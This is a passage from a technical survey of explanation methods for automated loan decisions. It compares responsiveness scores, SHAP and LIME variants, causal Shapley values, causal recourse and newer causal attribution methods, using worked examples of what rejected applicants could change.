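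BEUC wants guidelines that make Article 86 explanations "actionable", by which it mainly means useful for spotting violations and filing complaints. That is valuable, but it won't necessarily help anyone get a loan next time. Although the US and EU rules both require reasons, neither clearly requires advice that works.

### Features are not actions

A lender that wants to give advice has to translate features into actions, and Barocas and colleagues argue that this is harder than it looks. Some features are easy to translate, such as having too many lines of credit, which someone can fix by cancelling a card or paying off a loan. But people can't just increase their income. They can look for a better-paid job, ask for a raise or work more hours, and each of these affects other features differently.

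Their example uses income and length of employment, which I illustrate here with invented numbers. Suppose a lender adds an applicant's income in thousands of dollars to ten times her years in her current job, and approves at 65. She earns 40,000 dollars and has been in her job for two years, so she scores 60. The recommended changes would be to earn 5,000 dollars more or to stay for another six months. If she takes a new job that pays 50,000 dollars, she gets twice the recommended increase, but her years in the job drop to zero and her score falls to 50. If she stays for three more months and gets a raise of 2,500 dollars, she reaches 65 and gets the loan with only half the recommended raise.

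Timing also matters. If the raise would take six months of gruelling work, she would be better off waiting, since six more months in the job are enough on their own. Someone who needs the money now can't wait, so for her the useful feature is income. The lender can't tell from the features alone which of these people it is writing to.

People can also change a feature without doing what the lender intended, for example by borrowing money from a relative for a week to raise their savings. Barocas and colleagues treat this kind of gaming as part of the same problem. Advice always relies on some causal model of how actions change features, even if nobody has written it down.

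### Counting the actions that work

Cheon and colleagues specify part of this model. Their responsiveness score for a feature is the share of feasible actions on that feature that lead to the desired prediction.

The method starts with the same kind of constraints as any reachable set. Some only keep the data consistent. For example, the number of late payments must be whole, each person has exactly one housing category (owned, rented or other), and someone without a savings account has a balance of zero. Experts can state these rules in ordinary language, and the software turns them into equations.

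The software then considers changes to one feature at a time. An action on feature $j$ moves the person to

$$x' = x + v + z(v),$$

where $v$ changes only feature $j$ and $z(v)$ contains the effects on other features, such as the extra years of age that come with a longer account history. The action set $A_j(x)$ contains every feasible $v + z(v)$. The reachable set for the feature, $R_j(x)$, contains the inputs that these actions lead to. It is smaller than the full reachable set, which also includes the results of acting on several features at once. When the reachable set is finite, the responsiveness score is

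$$\mu_j(x) = \frac{1}{|R_j(x)|} \sum_{x' \in R_j(x)} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x') = \text{approve}\big].$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the model approves $x'$ and 0 otherwise, so a feature's score is the fraction of its reachable points that the model approves. A feature with no reachable points scores 0.

If the 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor changes only her loans, she can get down to two, one or zero. The model approves her at two and at zero, so loans score 2/3. If she changes only the guarantor, the one new point she can reach is three loans with a guarantor. The model approves her there, so the guarantor scores 1. Age scores 0 because she can't change it. A letter based on these scores would name the guarantor first and then loans, whereas SHAP with a background of no loans and no guarantor gave all the credit to loans.

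Responsiveness scores can also change after an action. If she pays off two loans, she is still rejected, but her only remaining action on loans is to pay off the last one, which would get her approved. The score for loans therefore rises from 2/3 to 1. She has little reason to object to this change, because the new score correctly describes her new options.

When features have few possible values, the software can list the whole reachable set. For each candidate change to a feature, it solves an optimization problem to find the smallest feasible action that includes this change. Since the same change may have several possible side effects, the software then excludes that action and looks for another. When no feasible actions are left, it moves on to the next change.

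Continuous features have too many values to enumerate, so the software proposes random changes within simple limits, discards those that violate constraints linking several features, and stops once it has enough feasible ones. The share of these that lead to approval estimates the score. Cheon and colleagues use 500 samples. If 1% of the feasible actions worked, the chance that all 500 would fail would be $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%, so a feature with no successes is probably close to useless.

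None of this requires access to the model's internals. The reachable sets don't depend on the model, so a lender can compute them once and use them to compare several models before choosing one.

### The lending study

Cheon and colleagues tested explanations on three public datasets: one from the credit-scoring company FICO, with 5,842 people, the German credit dataset, with 1,000, and Give Me Some Credit, with 120,268. They made the features discrete so they could list every reachable point, then fitted logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. For each person a model rejected, they listed up to four features, the number that US regulators recommended for adverse action notices. They used only constraints that hold for everybody.

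With logistic regression on the FICO data, 92.7% of LIME explanations and 77.3% of SHAP explanations named no responsive feature, meaning one that the person could change on its own to reverse the decision. Much of this isn't due to the attribution methods. Of the people this model rejected, 22.2% couldn't change the decision whatever they did, and another 36.8% needed to change at least two features together. Even an ideal list of single features would therefore have failed 59.0% of them. SHAP named a responsive feature for about 55% of the remaining 41.0%, and LIME did so for about 18%.

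The choice of model also greatly affects how many rejected people have recourse. On the same data, XGBoost rejected about as many people as logistic regression (57.0% and 56.1%), but 53.1% of those it rejected had no way to change the decision, and no explanation method can give them one. By contrast, random forests on Give Me Some Credit left only 0.2% of rejected people without recourse.

Explanations built from responsiveness scores named only responsive features. This was guaranteed, because the test used the same reachable sets as the scores. They also named fewer features, 2.3 on average for logistic regression on the FICO data, while the attribution methods always named four. If most people have fewer than four responsive features, a method that always names four will usually include some unresponsive ones.

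### Why removing unchangeable features isn't enough

An obvious fix is to set the score of every feature that nobody can change to zero, so that changeable features take their places in the list. Cheon and colleagues call the resulting methods action-aware SHAP and action-aware LIME. The table gives the results for logistic regression. The second column shows the share of rejected people who could succeed by changing one feature, and the remaining columns show the share of explanations that named at least one responsive feature.

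| Dataset | One change is enough | LIME | Action-aware LIME | SHAP | Action-aware SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | 41.0% | 7.3% | 23.2% | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| German credit | 74.2% | 8.3% | 40.6% | 0.0% | 34.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 72.4% | 34.5% | 44.0% | 53.2% | 66.9% |

The repair, action-aware SHAP, does help. On the Give Me Some Credit data, it helps about 92% of the people it could have helped. On the German data, where people can change only 9 of the 36 features, it fails to help more than half of the people it could have helped. On the FICO data, 70.3% of its explanations contain no responsive features, and only 0.2% contain responsive features alone.

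The filter checks only whether people can change a feature in principle, not whether any change open to a particular person would alter the decision. Cheon and colleagues give an example of a model with two yes-or-no features, being at least 60 years old and having at least $60,000 in savings. In their data, 30 of the 40 younger people with high savings repay, but only 10 of the 40 older people with high savings do. Low savers mostly default in both age groups. The most accurate model therefore approves only younger people with high savings and rejects everyone aged 60 or over.

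A 65-year-old with low savings is denied a loan, and SHAP compares her with a younger person with high savings who would be approved. Switching either age or savings to her value is enough to turn approval into rejection, and switching the other then changes nothing. SHAP averages over both orders, so it attributes half of the rejection to age and half to savings. An action-aware version removes age and leaves savings as the only reason, which is worse than the original explanation. She could save for years without any chance of a loan, and the lender would have hidden the feature that made her efforts hopeless. Both of her responsiveness scores are 0, which would at least alert the lender.

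Counterfactual SHAP is a subtler fix that keeps the Shapley formula but uses a person's counterfactual explanations as the background, so the scores measure the gap between that person and inputs the model would approve. For the 24-year-old, the background could be her two nearest approved points, one with two loans and no guarantor and the other with three loans and a guarantor. Each differs from her in one feature, so loans and the guarantor each get half the credit and age gets none. This is a better guide than a list with only loans. Counterfactual SHAP can also credit two features that have to change together, even when both have a responsiveness score of 0.

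But it wouldn't show her that paying off two loans fails, and its scores depend on which counterfactuals someone chooses. For the 65-year-old, a program that ignored the constraints would find a younger person with high savings and again attribute half of the decision to savings. If the program respected the constraints, it would find no counterfactual, which would be more useful as long as the lender noticed.

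### How much to change, and in which direction

A responsive feature can still mislead an applicant if the letter doesn't specify how much to change it. Cheon and colleagues repeated part of their study with continuous features, using XGBoost on the Give Me Some Credit dataset. One applicant was using 99% of her available credit (a utilisation of 0.99). The model would have approved her at any utilisation below 0.504, and also between 0.651 and 0.677. She would therefore have got the loan at 0.66 but not at 0.55, even though 0.55 means less debt. If every lower value is equally likely, utilisation has a responsiveness score of about 0.54, but she couldn't tell from that score that the model would reject her at 0.55.

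The required change can also be in a surprising direction. Another applicant, who earned 4,100 a month, could get approval by changing her income, but only if it fell by at least 581. If a letter listed income as a reason, she would almost certainly try to raise it.

In this experiment, fewer than 7% of the SHAP and LIME explanations included even one feature that was responsive, kept working past some threshold and moved in the direction most people would expect. None consisted entirely of such features.

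Cheon and colleagues reply that reachable sets contain the missing information. A lender can check whether approval continues beyond a threshold. If it does, the lender can print the threshold and the direction, and if not, the range that works. The applicant with a utilisation of 0.99 could then learn that she needs to get to 0.50 or lower, which is much safer than aiming for the narrow band around 0.66.

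### Weak points of the score

The score counts every feasible action equally, although people don't choose actions at random. This makes it sensitive to limits that may be arbitrary. Suppose a model approves anyone who earns 50,000 dollars, and an applicant earns 40,000. If the constraints cap income at 60,000, half of the possible increases succeed and income scores 0.5. Cheon and colleagues note that lenders can use loose bounds for features without natural limits, such as a billion for income. With that cap, nearly every possible increase succeeds and the score is practically 1, but the applicant is no more likely to get a raise.

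They sensibly suggest weighting actions by their cost, but their formula adds up the costs of the successful actions. Ranking features from high to low would then favour high-cost changes, and ranking them from low to high would put features that never work at the top. Weighting each action by how likely the person is to manage it would make more sense. If the weights for the 24-year-old are 0.7 for paying off one loan, 0.2 for two and 0.1 for three, loans score 0.8 instead of 2/3.

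Cheon and colleagues describe scores under constraints that apply to everybody as an upper bound on the true scores, since a particular person may face additional limits. The bound holds for a score of 0, because removing options can't create a success, but additional limits can raise or lower a positive score. If the 24-year-old can afford to pay off only one loan, her only action on loans works, and the score rises from 2/3 to 1. If she can afford to pay off at most two, it falls to 1/2. A lender can therefore trust the zeros much more than the positive scores. Additional limits also can't give anyone recourse, so the 22.2% of people without it is a minimum, and the real share is probably higher.

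Looking at one feature at a time also misses combinations. Under the product model $s \times i$ with a threshold of 8, suppose the applicant with savings of 1 and income of 3 can raise her savings to at most 2 and her income to at most 4. Raising only her savings gives 6 and raising only her income gives 4, so both features score 0, but raising both gives 8, which meets the threshold. Cheon and colleagues recommend warning people who need joint changes not to treat features as independent. They also propose a robust version of the score for cases where other features drift while someone is working on one of them. It takes the worst success rate over all small changes to the other features. This accounts for unfavourable drift but doesn't identify the combinations of changes people need.

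A more serious problem is what to tell people whom no single change would help. Cheon and colleagues would withhold explanations from people who cannot change their predictions and notify developers or regulators instead. In the FICO experiment with logistic regression, 59.0% of rejected people got no list of features, including those who needed to change several features together. This is hard to reconcile with the US rules that Barocas and colleagues describe, which require lenders to disclose the actual principal reasons.

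The 65-year-old has an especially strong interest in learning that her age was a reason for the decision, because she may want to contest it. Yet age will always have a responsiveness score of 0. Cheon and colleagues point out that audits can check for discrimination separately, but a rejected applicant doesn't see the audit, and she may be the person best placed to object. Lenders could avoid the conflict by sending two lists, one of the reasons for the decision and one of the changes that would lead to approval.

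The study didn't involve real applicants either. It showed which changes to the data would alter a model's output, but nobody received a letter and tried to follow it, so the results don't show whether people would attempt the changes, how long the changes would take or how often people would succeed.

The experiments also assumed that every action has fixed, known effects on other features. Cheon and colleagues argue that their method could handle uncertain effects, given a probabilistic model of the person, but they concede that such causal assumptions are difficult to check for an individual. Mistaken assumptions can harm applicants. In the example with income and length of employment, a constraint list that omitted the link between them would score income as responsive. The applicant who followed that advice and took the job at 50,000 dollars would end up further from approval.

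## The case that an explanation should follow causes in the world

The advice to take the better-paid job failed because changing jobs reset the applicant's years of employment. That link isn't in the lender's model, which describes only how features affect the output. The basic argument for explanations that follow causes is that an applicant can't predict the results of her own actions without also knowing how features affect each other in the world.

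### Writing down what causes what

The standard tool is a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its causes and of noise. The noise stands for everything the equations leave out. Take the applicant with savings of 1 and income of 3 again, and suppose that each unit of income adds half a unit of savings:

$$i = u_i, \qquad s = \tfrac{1}{2}\,i + u_s.$$

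Her income alone would give her 1.5 units of savings, but she has only 1, so her noise term $u_s$ is −0.5, perhaps because her rent is high.

An action then becomes an intervention. The do-operator, written $do(i := 5)$, replaces the equation for income with the constant 5 and leaves the other equation alone. To predict what would happen to this applicant, we keep her noise at −0.5 and recalculate. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) calls this a structural counterfactual. Her savings become $2.5 - 0.5 = 2$. Under the linear model $2s + i$, her score rises from 5 to 9, and she gets the loan.

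The gradient of that model is $(2, 1)$, which implies that 2 more units of income are worth only 2 points. That would leave her at 7, below the threshold of 8. The gradient is right about the model, but the total effect also includes the path through savings:

$$\frac{df}{di} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial i} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial s}\,\frac{ds}{di} = 1 + 2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 2.$$

Income affects savings, but not the reverse. If she raises her savings to 3 by some other means, $do(s := 3)$ replaces the savings equation and her income stays at 3. People who already have savings of 3 tend to earn more than people with savings of 1, because their higher income led them to save more. Looking them up would therefore not show how raising her savings affects her income.

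### The lender's decision and the borrower's repayment

An action can change both the model's prediction and the outcome it tries to predict, which here is whether the applicant would repay the loan. It can also change one without the other. Borrowing from a relative for a week, as in the earlier example, improves the prediction but not her ability to repay. If she gets on better terms with her landlord and pays less rent, repaying becomes easier, possibly long before any feature in the model changes.

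Georgiades and Varnava (2026), in *CAS*, write the two targets side by side:

$$f(x) - f_{\text{base}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[Y(a_1) - Y(a_0) \mid X = x\big].$$

SHAP and LIME explain the gap between a person's prediction and a reference prediction. The effect of an action is the expected difference in the real outcome $Y$ between taking the action and not taking it, for people with features $x$. A feature can contribute a lot to the prediction gap even if changing it has no effect on the outcome, for example if it is a symptom of the outcome rather than a cause.

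A rejected applicant needs the prediction to change, but she also benefits from avoiding default, which is the lender's main concern. Some recourse methods therefore recommend only actions that improve the real outcome. This restriction becomes important once the lender refits its model.

### The dispute over absent features

The SHAP formula needs a value $v(S)$ for each set $S$ of known features, and there are three candidates:

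$$
\begin{aligned}
v_{\text{cond}}(S) &= \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big],\\
v_{\text{marg}}(S) &= \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big],\\
v_{\text{causal}}(S) &= \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big].
\end{aligned}
$$

The conditional version averages over people who share the known feature values. The marginal version fixes those values and draws the other features, $X_{\bar S}$, from the whole population. The causal version averages over what would happen if someone set the known features to those values in the world.

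Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that Lundberg and Lee's marginal approximation was right and their conditional definition wrong. Their example is a model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, which does not use its second input, in a population where the two features are always equal and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both features are 1, the output is 1 and the average output is one half. The marginal version attributes the whole difference to $x_1$. The conditional version splits the difference equally, giving each feature a quarter, because knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$. Half of the credit therefore goes to a feature that the model does not use.

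Their argument for the marginal version is itself causal. They distinguish a real person's features from the numbers typed into the algorithm. Typing in a different income doesn't change the savings field, however closely the two are related in life. Intervening on some inputs therefore leaves the others with their usual distribution, as in the marginal version. That version requires no knowledge of causes in the world beyond the fact that the inputs cause the output.

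In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) intervene on the person's real features instead. They object that the marginal version can show only direct effects, so it ignores a root cause that acts through other features. The name "interventional SHAP" is confusing because it usually means the marginal version, as in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023), although Heskes's version also intervenes.

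A small example shows how much the answers differ. Suppose a lender's model uses only savings, $s$, and predicts $f = 2s$. Applicants have average savings of 3 and an average income of 4, and those with an income of 3 have average savings of 2.5. An applicant with savings of 1 and an income of 3 gets a prediction of 2, which is 4 below the average prediction of 6.

In the marginal version, income gets 0 and savings gets −4. In the conditional version, learning her income first lowers the expected output from 6 to $2 \times 2.5 = 5$, a contribution of −1. Learning it after her savings changes nothing. Income's average contribution over both orders is −0.5, which leaves −3.5 for savings.

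The causal version depends on why income and savings are related. If income causes savings, then setting income to 3 lowers expected savings to 2.5, and the scores match the conditional ones. If savings cause income (through interest, say), or if family wealth causes both, setting income has no effect on savings, and the scores match the marginal ones.

| Scores for income, savings | Income causes savings | Savings cause income, or wealth causes both |
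|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0, −4 | 0, −4 |
| Conditional | −0.5, −3.5 | −0.5, −3.5 |
| Causal | −0.5, −3.5 | 0, −4 |

Both columns use the same data and model. Only the causal version distinguishes between the columns, and it can do so only because someone specified the direction of the arrow.

Even the causal score can't quite be used as advice. If income causes savings, one more unit of income would raise her savings by 0.5 and her prediction by 1, but income's score is only −0.5. This is because savings has already switched in one of the two orders, so income can no longer affect the output. Heskes and colleagues consider an asymmetric variant that uses only the orders in which causes come before effects. It gives income −1 and savings −3, so income's score matches the size of the gain from closing the income gap.

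That variant has a stability problem, though. Take a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is on. When the output is 1, each feature normally scores 1/4. If an analyst declares that the first feature comes before the second in the causal order, the scores change to 0 and 1/2, even if the first has no effect on the second.

Heskes and colleagues' example with real data uses bike rentals in Washington, D.C. An XGBoost model predicted 6,117 rentals for a day in October and 6,241 for a day in December. Both days were about 13 degrees Celsius, which is cool for October and mild for December. Marginal SHAP attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature and gave the two days nearly the same scores. Causal Shapley values also attributed part of each prediction to the season, so the explanations for the two days differed.

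Each side seems to be right about its own question. An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses an applicant's gender needs the marginal version, because the causal and conditional versions can credit a feature that the model never uses. An applicant who is planning a year ahead needs something closer to the causal version. That version could be a problem in a US rejection letter, where lenders have to give the actual reasons, because it might list income when the model didn't use it. Conditional scores seem less useful as advice, because they credit correlations that reflect neither how the model works nor what the applicant's actions would change.

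### When the process matters as well as the output

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that checks credit scores only for men and rejects everyone else. Alice has bad credit and is rejected. SHAP tends to split responsibility roughly evenly between her gender and her credit, although the bank never checked her credit. Changing either feature alone would not have helped her, so a simple what-if test would identify neither as a cause.

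Another bank could check credit first and look at gender only if the credit is good. It would approve exactly the same people as the first bank, so any attribution computed from inputs and outputs alone would be identical for both. Yet the first bank rejected Alice for her gender, while the second would reject her for her credit. The causal model has to include the steps of the decision to distinguish the two cases.

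Urbaniak and colleagues test whether something was a cause by varying it while holding some intermediate steps at what actually happened. Suppose Alice was refused a loan. If she had been a man and still hadn't failed a credit check, she would have got it, so gender was the cause. Their method, Probabilistic Causal Impact, averages over many choices of what to hold fixed and produces a graded score. It requires a fitted causal model that can simulate these alternatives. The result gives Alice grounds for a complaint, but not a way to get the loan.

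### From the nearest approved profile to an action

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, object that a counterfactual explanation tells people "where they need to get to, but not how to get there". Their alternative, causal recourse, looks for the cheapest intervention instead of the nearest approved profile:

$$\min_{x'} \; \text{dist}(x', x) \;\; \text{s.t. } f \text{ approves } x' \qquad\text{versus}\qquad \min_{A} \; \text{cost}(A; x) \;\; \text{s.t. } f \text{ approves } x^{A}.$$

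Here $x^A$ is the person's profile after the set of interventions $A$, including the downstream effects and with her noise held fixed.

In their example, a lender approves people whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches 225,000 dollars. An applicant has a salary of 75,000 and a balance of 25,000, so she reaches only 200,000. The nearest approved profiles have either a salary of 100,000 or a balance of 30,000. But people save 30% of their salary, so her noise term is $25{,}000 - 0.3 \times 75{,}000 = 2{,}500$. If she gets a raise to 85,000, her balance rises to $25{,}500 + 2{,}500 = 28{,}000$ and her total is exactly 225,000. She needs a raise of 10,000 dollars instead of the 25,000 in the counterfactual explanation.

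She also wouldn't end up at the nearest profile with the higher salary, because to earn 100,000 and still have a balance of 25,000, she would have to spend every extra dollar. Karimi and colleagues prove that copying the changes in a counterfactual explanation generally leads to the profile it describes only if the changed features have no effects on others. Copying the changes still works when the side effects help, as here, but it requires more change than necessary, and it may fail when the side effects hurt. Karimi and colleagues give the example of a farming team that follows a counterfactual explanation and moves its rice paddy uphill, only to find that the lower temperature cancels the benefit of the elevation.

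Reachable sets can also include side effects, as in the software behind responsiveness scores, but someone has to enter each effect as a constraint. A structural causal model derives the effects from its equations and the person's own noise. This is more powerful but requires much more knowledge. The calculation above requires that every equation is fully known, that the equations can be solved for the noise, and that there are no hidden common causes.

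### The 2026 methods

*Causal Integrated Gradients* uses a path that follows the causal graph. For each feature caused by other features, it fits a small model that predicts the feature from its causes, and it treats whatever the model doesn't predict as the feature's own contribution. A feature's score is then its direct effect on the output plus its effects through the features it influences.

In the linear model $2s + i$, with the usual background of savings 3 and income 4, ordinary Integrated Gradients gives the applicant −4 for savings and −1 for income. If each unit of income adds half a unit of savings, *Causal Integrated Gradients* would give −3 and −2. The income score now matches the 2 points she would gain by closing the income gap, but the savings score no longer matches the 4 points she would gain by raising savings by 2. These gains add up to 6, while the whole gap in the model's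 output is 5, because half a unit of savings counts towards both. A complete attribution therefore cannot report both gains correctly here.

In tests on synthetic data with known causes, the new method's ranking of root causes agreed almost perfectly with their true effects on the model's output. Causal Shapley values did almost as well but took hours to compute, while the new method took minutes. Ordinary Integrated Gradients did much worse. On simulated gene-expression data, the new method was the best at finding the genes that control the others.

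The third test used real cells exposed to interferon, an immune signal, and the true graph was unknown. The method again ranked the controlling genes higher than the other methods did. Ordinary Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP, a SHAP method for neural networks, were better at finding the genes whose activity had changed most. The paper describes the method as "true to the data rather than to the model" and advises against using it for debugging.

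The Causal Attribution Score (CAS) moves from the prediction to the real outcome. An analyst declares a set of actions, each with a baseline level and a target level, and estimates the expected outcome for every combination of actions. Shapley values divide the joint effect among the actions, and the local score is each action's share of the total size:

$$\text{CAS}_j(x) = \frac{|\phi_j(x)|}{\sum_k |\phi_k(x)|}.$$

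Suppose debt counselling raises the chance of repayment by 6 percentage points and a longer loan term lowers it by 2. Counselling then scores 75% and the longer term 25%. These scores would not change if both effects were a hundred times smaller or had the opposite signs. Georgiades and Varnava provide a signed version of the scores, and they warn that anyone choosing an action must keep the raw effects.

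In eight simulations with three actions and known effects, the score had an average error of 0.107, against 0.173 for a method that considers one action at a time. The advantage grew when actions interacted strongly and disappeared when they didn't interact, as the theory predicts. The methods differed less in picking the most important action, which the score identified correctly 80.3% of the time and the other method 77.5%.

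Feature-CAS, a related score used for real data, shows which characteristics of people account for differences in the estimated effect of a treatment. In a Pennsylvania experiment that offered unemployed people a bonus for finding work, having exactly one dependent ranked 13th in SHAP's explanation of predicted unemployment and 2nd in Feature-CAS. The two rankings explain different quantities, so the difference isn't evidence that either is wrong. Feature-CAS also doesn't imply that changing the characteristic would help anyone. The treatment effect estimates behind it were unstable as well. For one typical person, the estimated effect of the bonus on log unemployment duration was −0.075 in the main run but averaged −0.155 over five reruns, with a standard deviation of 0.120.

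In *FADO*, Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) try to estimate each feature's effect on the real outcome without a causal graph. The effect they estimate is the change in the average outcome when the feature is set to one standard deviation above its mean rather than one below, divided by the outcome's standard deviation. They generated synthetic tables from random structural causal models, for which they could compute the true effects, and trained a neural network to predict those effects from the table alone. Given a new table, the trained network estimates the effects of all features at once.

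They compared it with TreeSHAP, a fast form of SHAP for decision trees, on five simple causal patterns. The table shows averages over 50 random versions of each. TreeSHAP measures importance for prediction, so its numbers are best compared with each other rather than with the true effects.

| Feature | True effect on the outcome | FADO | TreeSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | 1.33 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
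| Shares an observed cause with the outcome | 0 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Cause that acts through another feature | 1.08 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| The feature it acts through | 1.58 | 1.10 | 0.60 |
| Result of the outcome | 0 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| Result of the outcome and of another feature | 0 | 0.00 | 0.53 |

TreeSHAP scores a feature caused by the outcome as highly as a direct cause. That is reasonable for explaining predictions, since such features predict the outcome well, but it misleads someone who wants to change the outcome, because changing that feature would have no effect on it. TreeSHAP also gives almost no credit to the cause that acts through another feature. FADO gets all of these patterns right, although it underestimates the effects, in several cases by about half.

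On 500 new synthetic models with five features and no hidden causes, FADO's estimates correlated at 0.98 with the true effects when the relations were linear and the noise non-Gaussian, compared with 0.51 for SHAP. FADO's correlation fell to 0.79 with Gaussian noise, where the direction of causation generally can't be determined from data alone. The test models came from the same families as the training data, which is a favourable setting for FADO.

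FADO did worse on real data. Flaxman and colleagues took data from a marketing experiment that randomly sent people e-mails and added a column that was a noisy copy of the outcome. FADO estimated this column's effect as 1.03, when the true effect was 0, and the e-mail's effect as −0.01. On 124 real randomised trials without added columns, FADO's estimates of the treatment's effect had a correlation of 0.85 with the trials' own results, compared with 0.96 for CausalPFN, a network built to estimate treatment effects.

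The methods in this section differ in what they measure and in what the user has to know beforehand.

| Method | What it measures | Causal knowledge it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, marginal SHAP | Effect of the model's inputs on the prediction | None about the world |
| Conditional SHAP | What knowing a feature reveals about the prediction | None, but the joint distribution of features |
| Causal Shapley values, *Causal Integrated Gradients* | Effect on the prediction, including effects through other features | A causal order or graph |
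| Causal recourse | Cheapest action that changes the prediction | Full equations |
| CAS | Effect of chosen actions on the real outcome | Enough to rule out confounding |
| FADO | Average effect of each feature on the real outcome | No graph, but training models that resemble the world |

Causal recourse would be the most useful method for an applicant seeking a loan decided by a fixed model, but it also has the most demanding requirements. FADO requires the least from its user, but it estimates average effects on repayment without using the lender's model.

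### Nobody has the causal graph

One objection is that lenders don't know the causal relations between their applicants' features. Karimi and colleagues' recommendation also depends on the numbers in the causal equations. Our applicant needs 3 more points under $2s + i$. If each unit of income adds half a unit of savings, a raise of 1.5 is enough. If it adds only a quarter of a unit, the same raise takes her to 7.25 and the lender rejects her again.

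Defenders can reply that leaving causes out is also a causal assumption. Counterfactual explanations guarantee recourse if no feature affects any other, and a lender that uses them as advice assumes this is so. That assumption is at least safe in this example, where the recommended raise of 3 is more than she needs, but not in the example with the new job, where the side effect works against the applicant. A lender that knows little about causes should therefore probably worry more about harmful side effects, which can make its advice fail, than about helpful ones, which only make the advice too demanding.

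Partial knowledge also helps. Causal Shapley values need only a rough order of groups of features, such as season before weather, and a judgement about whether features within a group influence each other or share a hidden cause. In *Causal Integrated Gradients*, adding extra arrows to the graph did almost no harm, but removing or reversing arrows made the results worse. This suggests including an arrow when in doubt, provided its direction is clear. For genes, researchers can look up many of the arrows in curated databases, but it's hard to see where a lender would find the equivalent for household finances. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) treats the true equations as unknown and takes a probabilistic approach to recourse.

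Hidden confounding is a harder problem. Suppose family wealth raises both income and savings, and a raise by itself adds nothing to savings. In the lender's records, savings could still rise by half a unit for each unit of income. The lender would then recommend a raise of 1.5, and the applicant would end up at 6.5 instead of 8. More records of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mistake.

Hidden confounders also affect the newer methods. *Causal Integrated Gradients* counts a hidden cause's influence as part of the affected feature's direct effect, which biases the size of the scores. When the comparison included hidden confounders, FADO's correlation with the true effects fell to 0.83, still well above SHAP's 0.48. Flaxman and colleagues also show that when several causal models fit the data equally well, their estimate approaches an average over those models, weighted by how common each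 was in training. A lender could then get an estimate that looks certain but mostly reflects the simulator. An experiment that randomly offered some applicants help with saving would provide much better evidence, but only about that action.

### Interventions that nobody could carry out

Even a correct causal model can yield impossible recommendations, because the do-operator can set any variable to any value, whether or not anyone has the means to do it. *A Resource-Aware Structural Causal Semantics for Feasibility Analysis of Counterfactuals* (Chakraborty, Pym and Caulfield, 2026) calls this the intervention–feasibility gap. In the paper's example, an alarm goes off, but the operator has too little time to respond and an accident follows. Setting "the operator aborts" to true in the causal model prevents the accident, so it looks as if the operator could have prevented it. The analysis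 should instead focus on why the operator had so little time.

One approach keeps the causal equations but restricts which interventions count. Each agent controls certain variables. Each action uses resources such as money or time, and an agent can take it only if a certain condition holds, judged by what the agent can observe. An alternative is open to an agent only if she can reach it through a sequence of such actions, with enough resources left for each one.

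This matters even when each action is possible on its own. Under the linear model, our applicant starts at 5 and needs 8. Raising her savings to 2 takes her to 7. Paying for a course that raises her income to 4 also takes her to 7, because it raises her savings to 1.5 as well. Doing both would give her savings of 2 and income of 4, bringing her to exactly 8. An ordinary causal model would lead us to recommend the combination. But if each action costs one unit of spare cash and she has only one, she can't do both.

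Restricting interventions in this way answers the objection in principle, but it can be hard to do in practice. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that deciding whether a feasible plan of limited length exists is NP-complete. Checking a proposed plan is quick, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. With a handful of features and two or three steps, the search probably won't be a problem for a lender. Getting the inputs is likely to be harder, because the lender would need to know how much spare cash she has and what else she needs it for.

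## Whether one explanation can be both stable and a guide to action

Even if the lender knows what each applicant can change, how each change would affect her other features, and how its model would respond, its advice may still be unstable. This is because two almost identical applicants sometimes need to change their features in opposite directions. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that, for some models, no attribution method can both guide every applicant correctly and remain stable.

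### What the theorem requires

The theorem treats an attribution as a direction in which to change the features. An attribution of $(2, 1)$ means the applicant should raise both savings and income, with savings rising twice as fast. This reading is natural for a gradient but less natural for SHAP, where a score of −4 for savings means that her savings counted against her, not that she should save less. But the theorem also covers any continuous rule for converting scores into directions, because the result is another attribution.

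Whether an arrow helps depends on what the person wants and how far she can go. A utility function $u_f(x, y)$ gives the value to her of moving from $x$ to $y$, and she is satisfied if it reaches a threshold $\tau$. If she wants a loan, the utility can be $f(y)$ and $\tau$ the lender's approval threshold. If she just wants a better credit score, it can be the gain $f(y) - f(x)$. She can move a distance of at most $\delta$, and a constraint set $C(x)$ contains the inputs that her other limits leave open. Her reachable set, which Fokkema and colleagues call the attainable set, is then

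$$R_\delta(x) = \{y \in C(x) : \|y - x\| \le \delta\}.$$

An attribution is recourse sensitive if it points towards a reachable input with enough utility whenever one exists:

$$\phi(x) = \alpha\,(y - x) \quad \text{for some } \alpha > 0 \text{ and some } y \in R_\delta(x) \text{ with } u_f(x, y) \ge \tau.$$

This definition is generous because it accepts an attribution of any length that points in a direction that works. If nothing within reach is good enough, any attribution passes. An attribution of length zero passes only if the person has no successful option or is already satisfied where she is.

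The stability requirement is just as mild, because the attribution only has to be continuous, meaning it never jumps between inputs that are arbitrarily close together. Limiting the Lipschitz ratio would be stricter, so a discontinuous attribution would fail that test too.

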